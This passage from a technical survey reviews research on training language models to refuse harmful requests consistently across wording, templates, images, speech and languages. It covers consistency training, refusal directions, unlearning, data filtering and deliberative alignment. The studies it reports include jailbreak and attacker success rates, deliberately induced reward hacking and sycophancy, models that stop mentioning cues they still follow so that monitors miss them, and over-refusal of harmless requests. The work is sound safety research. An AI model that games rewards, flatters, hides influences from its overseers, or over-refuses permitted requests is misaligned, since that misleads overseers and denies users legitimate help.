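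$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training lowers the average of $\delta_t$, which reaches zero when the model responds to the changed prompt exactly as the frozen copy responds to the plain one. In the Australian example, the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. Suppose the frozen copy gives them 0.02 and 0.98. If the model writes "Sydney", $\delta_t$ is $\ln(0.6/0.02) \approx 3.4$, which is a penalty. If it writes "Canberra", $\delta_t$ is $\ln(0.4/0.98) \approx -0.9$, which counts in its favour. The model therefore gets direct feedback on its wrong answers, whereas BCT only shows it the right one.

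For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a rewritten version, and tested them on 100 others. Before training, the rewritten test requests succeeded 32, 38 and 36 times out of 100 against Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. After on-policy training they succeeded 0, 0 and 1 times, and after BCT 0, 4 and 0 times. A test of 100 requests is too small to show which method works better, and a model with a true jailbreak rate of nearly 3% could still have no successes in 100.

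In a harder test, Han and colleagues trained an attacking model separately against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of requests against undefended models and on almost none after on-policy training. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT. The results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%, the abstract reports an average defence rate of 87%, and the introduction reports that the attacker succeeded 87% of the time. On-policy training does better on any of these figures, but the margin could be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 80.

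A developer may care more about the effect on other abilities. After BCT on jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b scored in single digits on Han and colleagues' tests of science questions, instruction following and mathematics, while the model trained on-policy kept much of its ability. The comparison may make BCT look worse than it is, because Han and colleagues ran it five to nine times over the same 100 examples, with a higher learning rate than they used for their own method. Irpan and colleagues ran BCT once over many more examples and saw no such collapse. On-policy training is slower, because the model has to write new responses throughout. The three jailbreak runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT, though partly on different hardware.

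### Penalising reliance on layout and wording

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the shortcuts that safety training creates. It found that, in models that reason at length before answering, refusals depended heavily on two superficial features. These were the chat template, the fixed markers that software puts around a user's message, and sensitive words such as "exploit", which also appear in harmless questions about computer security.

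For vocabulary, they hide each word of a harmful request in turn and measure how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that contain the most influential words, and these go into the training data with helpful answers. This resembles the matched harmless examples of Xue and colleagues, except that the words are chosen by measurement.

For layout, they use a consistency loss. The changed prompt $x'$ is the original with the model's attention to the template blocked. During reinforcement learning, the model responds to the ordinary prompt $x$, a judge scores the response for safety, and the loss is

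$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -G\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')$$

where $G$ is 1 if the safety score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This is the BCT loss with a gate, so the model never copies a response that the judge considers unsafe. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pg}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}$$

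The first term rewards good responses, and the second penalises drifting from a reference model. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks when the consistency term would otherwise outweigh the first. Supervised fine-tuning has no gate because the target is a safe demonstration from the dataset, which the model learns to produce both with and without the template.

The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning for safety (left of each arrow) with the same training plus DeShortcut-Align.

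| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Points lost without the template | Harmless requests refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.9% → 97.1% | 6.5 → 3.6 | 74.3% → 31.0% | 63.9 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.5% → 95.0% | 11.7 → 3.7 | 42.3% → 20.3% | 73.9 → 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 13.5 → 5.4 | 34.0% → 18.7% | 77.7 → 78.5 |

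The models became less dependent on the template and refused fewer harmless requests, but they defended slightly less well when the template was in place. They still refused harmless requests at a high rate. Before any of this safety training, the 7B model had refused only 1.7% of the same requests.

Liu and colleagues also removed each component in turn from the 7B model's training. Without the consistency loss, the model lost 12.9 points when the template was missing but refused only 28.7% of harmless requests. With the consistency loss but without the new harmless requests, it lost 2.6 points and refused 70.0% of harmless requests. The consistency loss therefore made refusals depend less on layout but did almost nothing to make them more accurate.

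### When the plain response is wrong

All these methods treat the model's response to the plain form of a request as correct. They push the model towards link safety, which a model that is unsafe in every format also satisfies. Irpan and colleagues kept unsafe responses out of the training data by dropping every request that the model answered in plain form, but this means their method can't help with those requests.

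In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. On average, ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, by 55.2 points, and BCT reduced it by 48.5. But sycophancy rose by 18.8 points under ACT and 10.0 under BCT, although BCT's results varied so much between runs that the rise under BCT could be chance.

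Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. Their reward-hacking models misbehaved in many different ways, so training them to be consistent disrupted the misbehaviour. The sycophantic models flattered in much the same way every time, even in response to plain prompts, and training copied that behaviour into their responses to other prompts. Irpan and colleagues' models mostly responded well to plain prompts, which is why the same methods reduced sycophancy there.

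This is less alarming for finished products than for models early in development. Averaged over the methods, sycophancy rose 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions that had already been post-trained. The weakening of refusals is harder to dismiss. On a standard test of harmful requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Some of that may come from further training of any kind, since harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals in the speech models that Roh and colleagues studied.

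Good behaviour can also cause harm if it spreads to situations where it is inappropriate. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop Gemma 3 27B from sounding distressed after users repeatedly rejected its answers. The distress almost disappeared, but the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to stay calm and keep helping, even when a request was dangerous.

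Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, address a different flaw. A model that learns to copy a whole response also learns not to mention whatever was added to the prompt, and it may stop mentioning a cue while still following it. Anyone who reads the model's reasoning to check on it would then miss the influence. Their method constrains only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model responds many times to each prompt, and each response to the changed prompt earns the reward

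$$r = -(p_{x'} - p_x)\,(T - p_{x'})$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and $p_{x'}$ and $p_x$ are the behaviour's rates on the changed and plain prompts. If a model picks the user's wrong answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that follows the cue earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$ and one that doesn't earns $+0.14$. Once the rates match, the reward is zero.

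Imran and colleagues tested this on two open models, using cues that favoured a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On kinds of cue absent from training, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as BCT did on Llama 3.1 8B, and more than BCT did on gpt-oss-20b. The models largely kept mentioning the cues. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, but it used 128 responses to each version of each question.

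Rate matching can make a model less safe if the target rate is wrong. If a model answers a harmful request 80% of the time in prose and 20% of the time as a table, matching the table to the prose would make the model answer it more often. Imran and colleagues' formula also allows the lowest rate among several versions as the target, which would pull both down to 20%. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the developer knew which requests were harmful, because the lowest rate of answering a harmless request may be over-refusal.

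### From changed wording to changed formats

Most of these studies kept the request in prose and changed what surrounded it. The exception, *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), trained across question formats.

| Study | What differed between the matched versions |
|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | User opinions, role-play, added text, long lists of requests |
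| Han and colleagues | User opinions, rewritten requests, a safety reminder |
| Liu and colleagues | Presence of the chat template |
| Africa and Mani | User opinions and other cues; for one method, answers in plain, step-by-step or JSON form |
| Gautam and colleagues | User opinions, jailbreak text, assumed personas, repeated rejection, supplied openings to the reply, trigger instructions |
| Imran and colleagues | Cues towards a wrong answer |
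| Wang and colleagues | Multiple-choice or true/false questions and open-ended prompts |

Wang and colleagues use multiple-choice and true/false versions as anchors, because a program can check the answers, whereas a language model has to judge open-ended ones and can be fooled. They show that simply penalising the difference between two formats is risky. If the model does well on one and badly on the other, it can close the gap by getting worse at the first. Their penalty avoids this by holding the anchor fixed:

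$$\Omega = \sum_{c \neq a} \left(R_c - \operatorname{sg}[R_a]\right)^2$$

$R_c$ is the model's average loss in format $c$, $R_a$ is its loss in the anchor format, and $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the value as a constant.

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B and counted a safety request as correct only if the model handled every version properly. On versions built differently from those used in training, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 13.7%, the two-way penalty 8.8% and the anchored penalty 60.8%. GPT-5.2 handled 85.1% of the individual prompts properly, but it handled every version properly for only 26.5% of the requests. The open-ended versions also used jailbreak wording, so the results don't separate the effect of format from the effect of wording. The anchors also need known correct answers, which removes part of the appeal of consistency training. Multiple-choice questions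 make good anchors only if they offer a safe option, and the ones written by Chen and colleagues did not.

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no test of consistency training on harmful requests in code, tables, speech or images. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) addresses correctness, not safety, across matched multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open-ended questions. The nearest work on images is *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), about models that point to objects in pictures. It reuses a model's own answers as targets for harmless requests but uses separate refusals for harmful ones.

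BCT and on-policy training could extend to these formats without changing the mathematics, since both need only a plain prompt and an equivalent one. For example, a developer could pair a typed request with a recording of it. ACT would be harder to extend because it compares activations at tokens the two prompts share. A request written as a sentence and the same request written as a table might share only the marker that ends the prompt, and a recording has no word tokens in common with the text.

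With consistency training, a developer doesn't have to write the responses, but would still have to produce examples in each format or show that training on a few formats carries over to the rest. The harmless examples are easy to produce, because the model's ordinary answer to the plain version serves as the target.

Copying the plain response exactly can also be the wrong goal. A program that sends a request in JSON may need JSON back, and a prose refusal could break it. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* describes one solution, a refusal that keeps the expected structure but fills in placeholder coordinates that point to nothing useful. Rate matching might suit such cases better than BCT, because it could require the same decision about whether to help while letting the form of the reply vary.

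## The case for changing what all formats share inside the model

Instead of collecting examples in every format, some researchers hope to change a part of the model that every input passes through. If the same language model processes photographs, recordings and typed sentences, one change to it might protect against harmful requests in any of them.

Researchers have tried two kinds of change. One makes images and speech resemble text inside the language model, so that the refusals it learned from text apply to them too. The other removes dangerous knowledge, so that the model has little harmful information to give in any format.

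### How images and speech reach the language model

A language model turns each token of text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer's outputs are called *hidden states*, and these are the activations that activation consistency training compares.

Many multimodal models consist of a finished language model with extra parts attached. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, describe the usual arrangement for images:

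$$e_I = V(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = P(e_I), \qquad y = L(e_T, e_{IT})$$

An image encoder $V$ turns the picture $x_I$ into numbers, and a projector $P$ converts those into the form of text embeddings. The language model $L$ takes them alongside the embeddings $e_T$ of the user's text and generates the reply $y$. Speech can work the same way. In the models Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built for *Understanding the Modality Gap*, an adapter shortens a speech encoder's output by a factor of five before it joins the text embeddings.

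Everything therefore goes through $L$. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that safety work should concentrate there, because each new modality adds combinations of inputs that no dataset will cover. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. They trained three models to stop giving harmful answers about images, changing only the image encoder, only the part that connects it to the language model, or only the language model. Only changing the language model affected how the models answered typed requests.

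Equivalent inputs can pass through the same layers and still be treated differently. Multiple-choice questions enter a language model as ordinary text, without a separate encoder, yet GPT-4o answered far more harmful questions in multiple-choice form than in equivalent open-ended form. For a model to treat equivalent inputs the same way, they must also produce similar hidden states at the layers where it begins to refuse.

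### Making images resemble text

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether refusals learned on text carry over to images. They collected 20,531 images of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption, and counted how often the reply was not toxic. Qwen-VL-Chat gave non-toxic replies to 88.73% of the captions about knives but only 5.40% of the pictures of them. All three models did about as well on captions as the language models they were built from, so adding vision had preserved their text refusals without extending them to images.

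To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues estimated which word the model would produce if it stopped at layer $j$, and compared this with the layer before:

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

Here $P_j(x)$ is the probability of the word $x$ at layer $j$. If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.01 to 0.2 between two layers, $D_j$ is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. The first layer at which an apologetic word rises more than any other word marks the start of the refusal. At these layers, the hidden states of an image and its caption were less alike than their similarity in meaning, as judged by a separate model, would suggest.

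When Xu and colleagues added the caption's average hidden state to the image's, the models refused more often, especially when they added it at those layers. This suggests that the mismatch causes at least part of the problem, but it isn't conclusive, because the caption's state also gives the model a description of the image in a form it already handles well.

Their remedy, *text-guided alignment* (TGA), changes how a model learns to see:

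1. Write a caption for each training image, and retrieve a related text from a collection of about 1.16 million.
2. Run the caption through the model and record its average hidden state at each layer, $C_j$.
3. Give the model the retrieved text, the image and an ordinary instruction, and record the average states $R_j$ for the retrieved text and $I_j$ for the image.
4. Train the model to answer the instruction correctly while also lowering the loss

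$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \left( -\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\left[1 + e^{\cos(R_j, C_j) - \cos(I_j, C_j)}\right] \right)$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second term penalises the model if the retrieved text, which is only roughly relevant, is closer to the caption than the image is. Suppose that at one layer the retrieved text has a cosine of 0.7 with the caption and the image has 0.5. The loss is $-0.5 + \ln(1 + e^{0.2}) \approx 0.30$. If training raises the image's cosine to 0.8, the loss falls to about $-0.16$.

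TGA works on the same principle as activation consistency training, but it compares averages over the whole image and the whole caption. This removes the need for the two inputs to share tokens, which was the obstacle to using activation consistency training across formats.

Xu and colleagues trained a TGA model on top of Mistral 7B without using harmful images paired with refusals. Averaged over the seven image categories, it passed 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. Its scores on general vision tests were similar to those of other models. Mistral itself passed about 34% of the time when given the captions, so roughly three-fifths of its text safety carried over to images. The whole approach is limited by the language model's own safety, since alignment can only transfer refusals that the language model already makes. Qwen's language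 model passed 76% of the time on the captions, so TGA might have passed more often if it had been built on that model.

The test also rewards some behaviour that few developers would want. For example, declining to describe a photograph of a cigarette or a glass of wine counts as a success, though it is over-refusal by most standards.

### Refusing spoken requests

In one study, refusals carried over to speech during ordinary training. Xiang and colleagues attached a speech encoder to four language models and trained them on 637,283 safety-filtered examples of spoken conversation. They used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the language model's parameters, and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices, here with 9 to 20 million parameters.

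At intervals they tested the models on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, in spoken and written form. They followed the protocol of VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, and reported a percentage for which higher is better. They don't define the score, but it is evidently the share of requests refused, since every AdvBench request is harmful and no other language model judges the replies.

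| Language model | Method | Speech, 2,000 steps | Speech, 10,000 steps | Text, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Full | 77.50% | 98.46% | 99.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 92.31% | 98.85% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Full | 75.38% | 98.65% | 99.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 93.27% | 99.23% | 99.42% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Low-rank | 32.17% | 84.42% | 88.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low-rank | 67.12% | 96.92% | 99.04% |
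| Llama 3.2 3B | Low-rank | 11.15% | 79.66% | 97.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low-rank | 85.96% | 96.92% | 99.42% |

The final gap between speech and text was at most about one percentage point with full fine-tuning, compared with 2 to 18 points with low-rank fine-tuning. The rise wasn't always steady. For example, the low-rank version of Llama 3.2 3B reached 84.42% at 8,000 steps and then fell.

Much of the increase probably came from better comprehension, because a model can't detect harm in a spoken request it can't understand. But refusals caught up much faster than other abilities. The fully fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B refused 98.65% of the harmful spoken requests but scored 22.64% on spoken multiple-choice science questions, about the same as guessing. It scored 59.12% on the written versions.

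A model may only need to recognize the topic to refuse a request, but it needs the details to answer a science question. If so, these models might also refuse harmless spoken questions about dangerous topics, which AdvBench doesn't test for. The requests were in English, and speech software generated the training recordings.

Xiang and colleagues also tested some public speech models. Qwen2-Audio scored 97.69% for safety on speech and 98.85% on text. BLSP was about equally unsafe in both, scoring 8.65% on speech and 7.88% on text.

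Xiang and colleagues found that models whose hidden states for speech and text pointed in more similar directions had smaller gaps between their overall spoken and written scores. The similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap under low-rank fine-tuning and 39% under full fine-tuning. This is consistent with the case for alignment, although the overall score combines refusal with four other tests.

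### The refusal direction

Alignment is only worth pursuing if the language model has a shared mechanism for refusing. The best evidence for one is the *refusal direction* that Roh and colleagues used in their audio study, a direction in the hidden states whose strength affects whether a model refuses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compute it by giving the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and subtracting the average hidden states:

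$$\mathbf{r}_{i,l} = \mathbf{v}^{\text{harmful}}_{i,l} - \mathbf{v}^{\text{harmless}}_{i,l}$$

The subscripts are the token position $i$, near the end of the prompt, and the layer $l$. Each combination of position and layer gives one candidate, and the researchers keep the one that most influences refusal.

A simplified model might have only two numbers in each hidden state. If harmful prompts average $(4, 2)$ and harmless ones $(1, 1)$, the direction from harmless to harmful is $(3, 1)$. To score a prompt along this direction, we multiply its state by the direction, number by number, add the results and divide by the direction's length, $\sqrt{10}$. The harmful average scores 4.4 and the harmless average 1.3. A harmful request in another language with the state $(2, 1.5)$ scores 2.4, which is above the harmless average but too low to be clearly harmful.

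Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. They translated prompts into 13 languages and computed a direction for each language. The directions were close to parallel, and changing a model's activity along the English one changed how often it refused in every language tested. When they strengthened this activity in Gemma 2 9B, the model answered no harmful requests in most languages, and the share it answered in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. Directions computed from German and Thai had similar effects.

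This shows that the languages share a mechanism for refusing, but the models recognised harm less reliably outside English. The hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups in English and overlapped more in other languages. The harmful requests that models answered lay between the groups. On a measure where higher scores mean greater separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese.

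The measure isn't a reliable guide to safety, though. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions from 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal. The sets included harmful requests, requests a model can't fulfill, requests too vague to answer, and one set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for vague or impossible requests.

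However, strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style.

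The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues varied the language of otherwise identical requests, whereas Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing. Together they suggest that a developer can't make a model safe in every format just by strengthening refusal, because over-refusal would rise as well. The model has to recognise harm in each format before a common refusal mechanism can help. Both studies used written prompts, so they don't show whether the same signal holds up while a model is using tools.

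### Unlearning from text alone

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether unlearning harmful text would also protect a model that reads images. They trained only the language model inside LLaVA, with a loss that has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(x_h, y_h) + \ell(x_h, y_r) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$$

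Here $\ell(x, y)$ is the negative log-probability of the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. Because the first term has a minus sign, training makes the harmful reply $y_h$ to the harmful prompt $x_h$ less likely. The second term makes a refusal $y_r$ more likely, and the third keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts. The second term is ordinary refusal training, so calling the method "unlearning" somewhat oversells it.

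The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of harmful image-and-text prompts, as judged by the guard model Llama Guard. The "narrow" image data contained only requests written inside images, and the "varied" data came from eight sources.

| Training | First set | Second set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69% | 37.50% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.52% | 1.79% | 2.2 hours |
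| Unlearning, narrow image data | 28.47% | 21.03% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, narrow image data | 61.11% | 38.22% | 13.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, varied image data | 7.86% | 6.79% | 14.3 hours |

Text-only unlearning reduced both rates to below 8% in about a sixth of the time. On LLaVA-1.6, it reduced them to about 2%. A second measure, which counts every reply that lacks a standard refusal phrase, was also below 8% on both models.

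The table supports a weaker claim than Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning from images as well as text offers no benefit. Their image unlearning used a small dataset in a single style, and fine-tuning on varied images came close to text-only unlearning on the first set. They acknowledge that the range of harms in the data matters more than its modality, but they didn't try unlearning on the varied images.

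The success of text-only unlearning is also puzzling, because Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaVA model on text alone and found little protection against harmful images. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to pair particular prompts with particular refusals, while unlearning discourages harmful continuations whatever came before. In one of their examples, the unlearned model began to comply, then refused midway through the sentence. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't fine-tune on the same text for comparison, so differences in data or testing could also explain why the two results differ.

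### Where unlearning fails to carry over

Balaji and colleagues repeated the experiment in both directions on three models that connect images to text in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 places image embeddings beside the text embeddings. InstructBLIP first compresses each image into 32 tokens. In IDEFICS, extra layers throughout the language model draw on the image.

Unlearning from text carried over well to a standard set of images containing written requests, where attack success rates fell below 5% on all three models. Unlearning from images carried over less well to text. The table gives results on 72 typed requests about 12 subjects that the models had unlearned from images. The first figure in each cell is the share of replies without a refusal phrase, and the second is the share that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

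| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning from images | With CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% / 36.1% | 40.3% / 13.9% | 43.1% / 1.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2% / 15.3% | 3.1% / 2.8% | 5.9% / 0.0% |
| IDEFICS | 100.0% / 31.9% | 31.9% / 9.7% | 27.8% / 0.0% |

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how tightly each design links images to text. InstructBLIP forces everything through a narrow channel, so a change made for images also affects text, whereas LLaVA can learn to process the two separately. If so, the success of unlearning would depend partly on architecture. But three models are a small sample, and they also differ in their image encoders and training.

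Three people labelled a sample of replies without knowing which model had written them, and their labels exposed errors in both measures. The phrase count wrongly included some useless, garbled replies as harmful. Llama Guard missed 74% of the harmful replies that models gave after unlearning, so the true rate could be nearly four times the rate Llama Guard measured. Unlearning still worked to some extent, since the share of replies the three people judged harmful fell by 36 percentage points.

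Text unlearning also looked weaker on a more varied set of images that showed written requests in 11 styles. Between 57.7% and 69.2% of the replies lacked a refusal phrase, and Llama Guard classified between 16.3% and 39.4% as unsafe. Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning had changed the models' usual responses without erasing the underlying knowledge. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the comparison leaves out the original models' rates on these images, so it can't show how much of the old behaviour came back.

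Their remedy, CrossInf, restricts unlearning to the parts of the language model that matter most to both modalities. It divides the model into blocks, each a single component of a single layer, and gives block $b$ the score

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_{i,j} \left| g_i^{\top} C_b^{-1} g_j \right|$$

$g_j$ summarises how strongly training example $j$, from the modality being unlearned, would change the block. $g_i$ does the same for example $i$ from the other modality, and $C_b$ adjusts for the usual size of these changes. A high score means that both modalities depend heavily on the block. Unlearning then changes only the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of blocks. Scoring used 50 examples from the other modality, all kept out of the training data, and added 4% to 9% to the training time.

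CrossInf reduced LLaVA's failures on the typed requests from ten to one, as measured by Llama Guard, but the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose slightly. Balaji and colleagues attribute the rise to garbled replies. CrossInf's effect on LLaVA is uncertain because Llama Guard misses so much after unlearning.

On the varied images, CrossInf reportedly cut the rate of replies without a refusal phrase to 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS. These figures use whichever share of blocks did best on that test. With the shares chosen for the other experiments, the rates were 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, and InstructBLIP did worse than with ordinary unlearning (57.7%). The second set is the better guide because a developer would have to choose the share before knowing how users will write their requests.

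### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can also avoid teaching a model dangerous knowledge. If a model never learned how to do something, rewriting the request as a table or reading it aloud shouldn't bring out the answer. This approach appeals most to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the original developer of such a model is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

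The Chinese company Moonshot filtered its data this way for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the model's growing skill at hacking to security material in general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable than Kimi K3.

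Filtering may be able to do more than this modest effect suggests. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so the filtering couldn't remove what the model had already learned in its original pretraining. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better on subjects that depend on specialised facts found in relatively few documents.

For the same reason, filtering can't help much with harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening message. It also doesn't stop a model from translating or reformatting dangerous instructions that a user supplies, which is the generation safety problem Maskey and colleagues described.

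The main drawback of removing knowledge is that useful knowledge is lost too. The skill an attacker uses to exploit a flaw also helps a defender find and fix it. Moonshot itself argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A model trained without security material is likely to be worse at this. K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Its general coding ability evidently survived, but the score doesn't measure how much defensive skill was lost.

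Unlearning can have similar side effects, which vary widely between models. Chakraborty and colleagues found that text-only unlearning left accuracy on questions about images unchanged. But a model trained to predict human preferences scored LLaVA-1.5's answers to ordinary written questions at 0.31, down from 0.49, while LLaVA-1.6's score barely changed. Balaji and colleagues found that unlearning from images cut IDEFICS's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures from 23.7% to 11.5% but had almost no effect on the other two models. With CrossInf, IDEFICS scored 31.7%, higher than before unlearning, which suggests that changing fewer parts of a model can avoid some of the damage.

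## The case for having the model reason about safety rules

A model that keeps its knowledge of dangerous subjects has to judge when to share it. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Developers can train them to use it to work out what a request means and check the request against written safety rules.

Reasoning about safety rules is attractive for unusual formats because the model can work out what a request means before judging it. If a harmful request arrives as a table, the model can restate it in its reasoning as a plain English sentence, the kind of request that safety training covers best, and judge that. Nobody has to write harmful tables for training, because the model does the conversion itself. A model that learned a new notation could use the same ability to recognize and refuse harmful requests in that notation straight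 away, so safety would grow with capability. That would come close to the parity between safety and capability that Wei and colleagues asked for.

A simple calculation shows what has to go right. Let $j$ be the probability that a model correctly judges a harmful request it has understood, and $f$ the probability that its answer follows from that judgement. Among the harmful requests it understands, the share that get a harmful answer is roughly

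$$1 - jf$$

If $j$ is 0.97 and $f$ is 0.98, the share is about 5%. If $f$ fell to 0.7 for tables, the share would be 32%, however well the model read them. The case for reasoning is that neither $j$ nor $f$ should depend on the request's original format once the model has restated it.

### Teaching the model the rules themselves

The best-known version is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which the company used for o1 and its other o-series reasoning models. OpenAI blamed earlier failures partly on models having to respond instantly, and partly on their having to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. The new method teaches the text of the rules directly:

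1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give it safety-related prompts along with the rules for the relevant kind of harm, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Use a second model, which has the same rules, to filter out poor examples.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples.
5. Improve the reasoning through reinforcement learning, with a judge model that has access to the rules scoring the results.

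The fourth step does most of the teaching. If $c$ is the recorded reasoning, $y$ the answer and $x$ the user's prompt, then

$$(c, y) \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid \text{rules}, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

The rules are in the prompt when the model produces the examples but not when it trains on them. To reproduce reasoning that cites a rule, the model has to learn what the rule is and when it applies. Bias-augmented consistency training also changes the prompt between these two steps, but it trains the model to ignore the text that differs. Here the model learns to behave as though the rules were still in the prompt.

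A developer could instead put the full rules in every prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this makes prompts long and responses slow, and the model may still overlook the rule that matters. Another reason to generate the examples automatically, according to OpenAI's full paper, is that fewer people are qualified to label models' answers as the models become more capable. The method needs no human-written reasoning or answers, so people can concentrate on evaluation.

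### What o1 showed

OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison can't show how much of this improvement came from the safety rules, because o1 was also a different and more capable model.

OpenAI also reported strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no figures for encoded or non-English requests. It does include an example in which o1 receives a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning, the model decodes the request, recognizes that the user wants help hiding from the police, consults the policy and refuses. We would expect this sequence if reasoning helps a model apply safety rules to unfamiliar inputs, but OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

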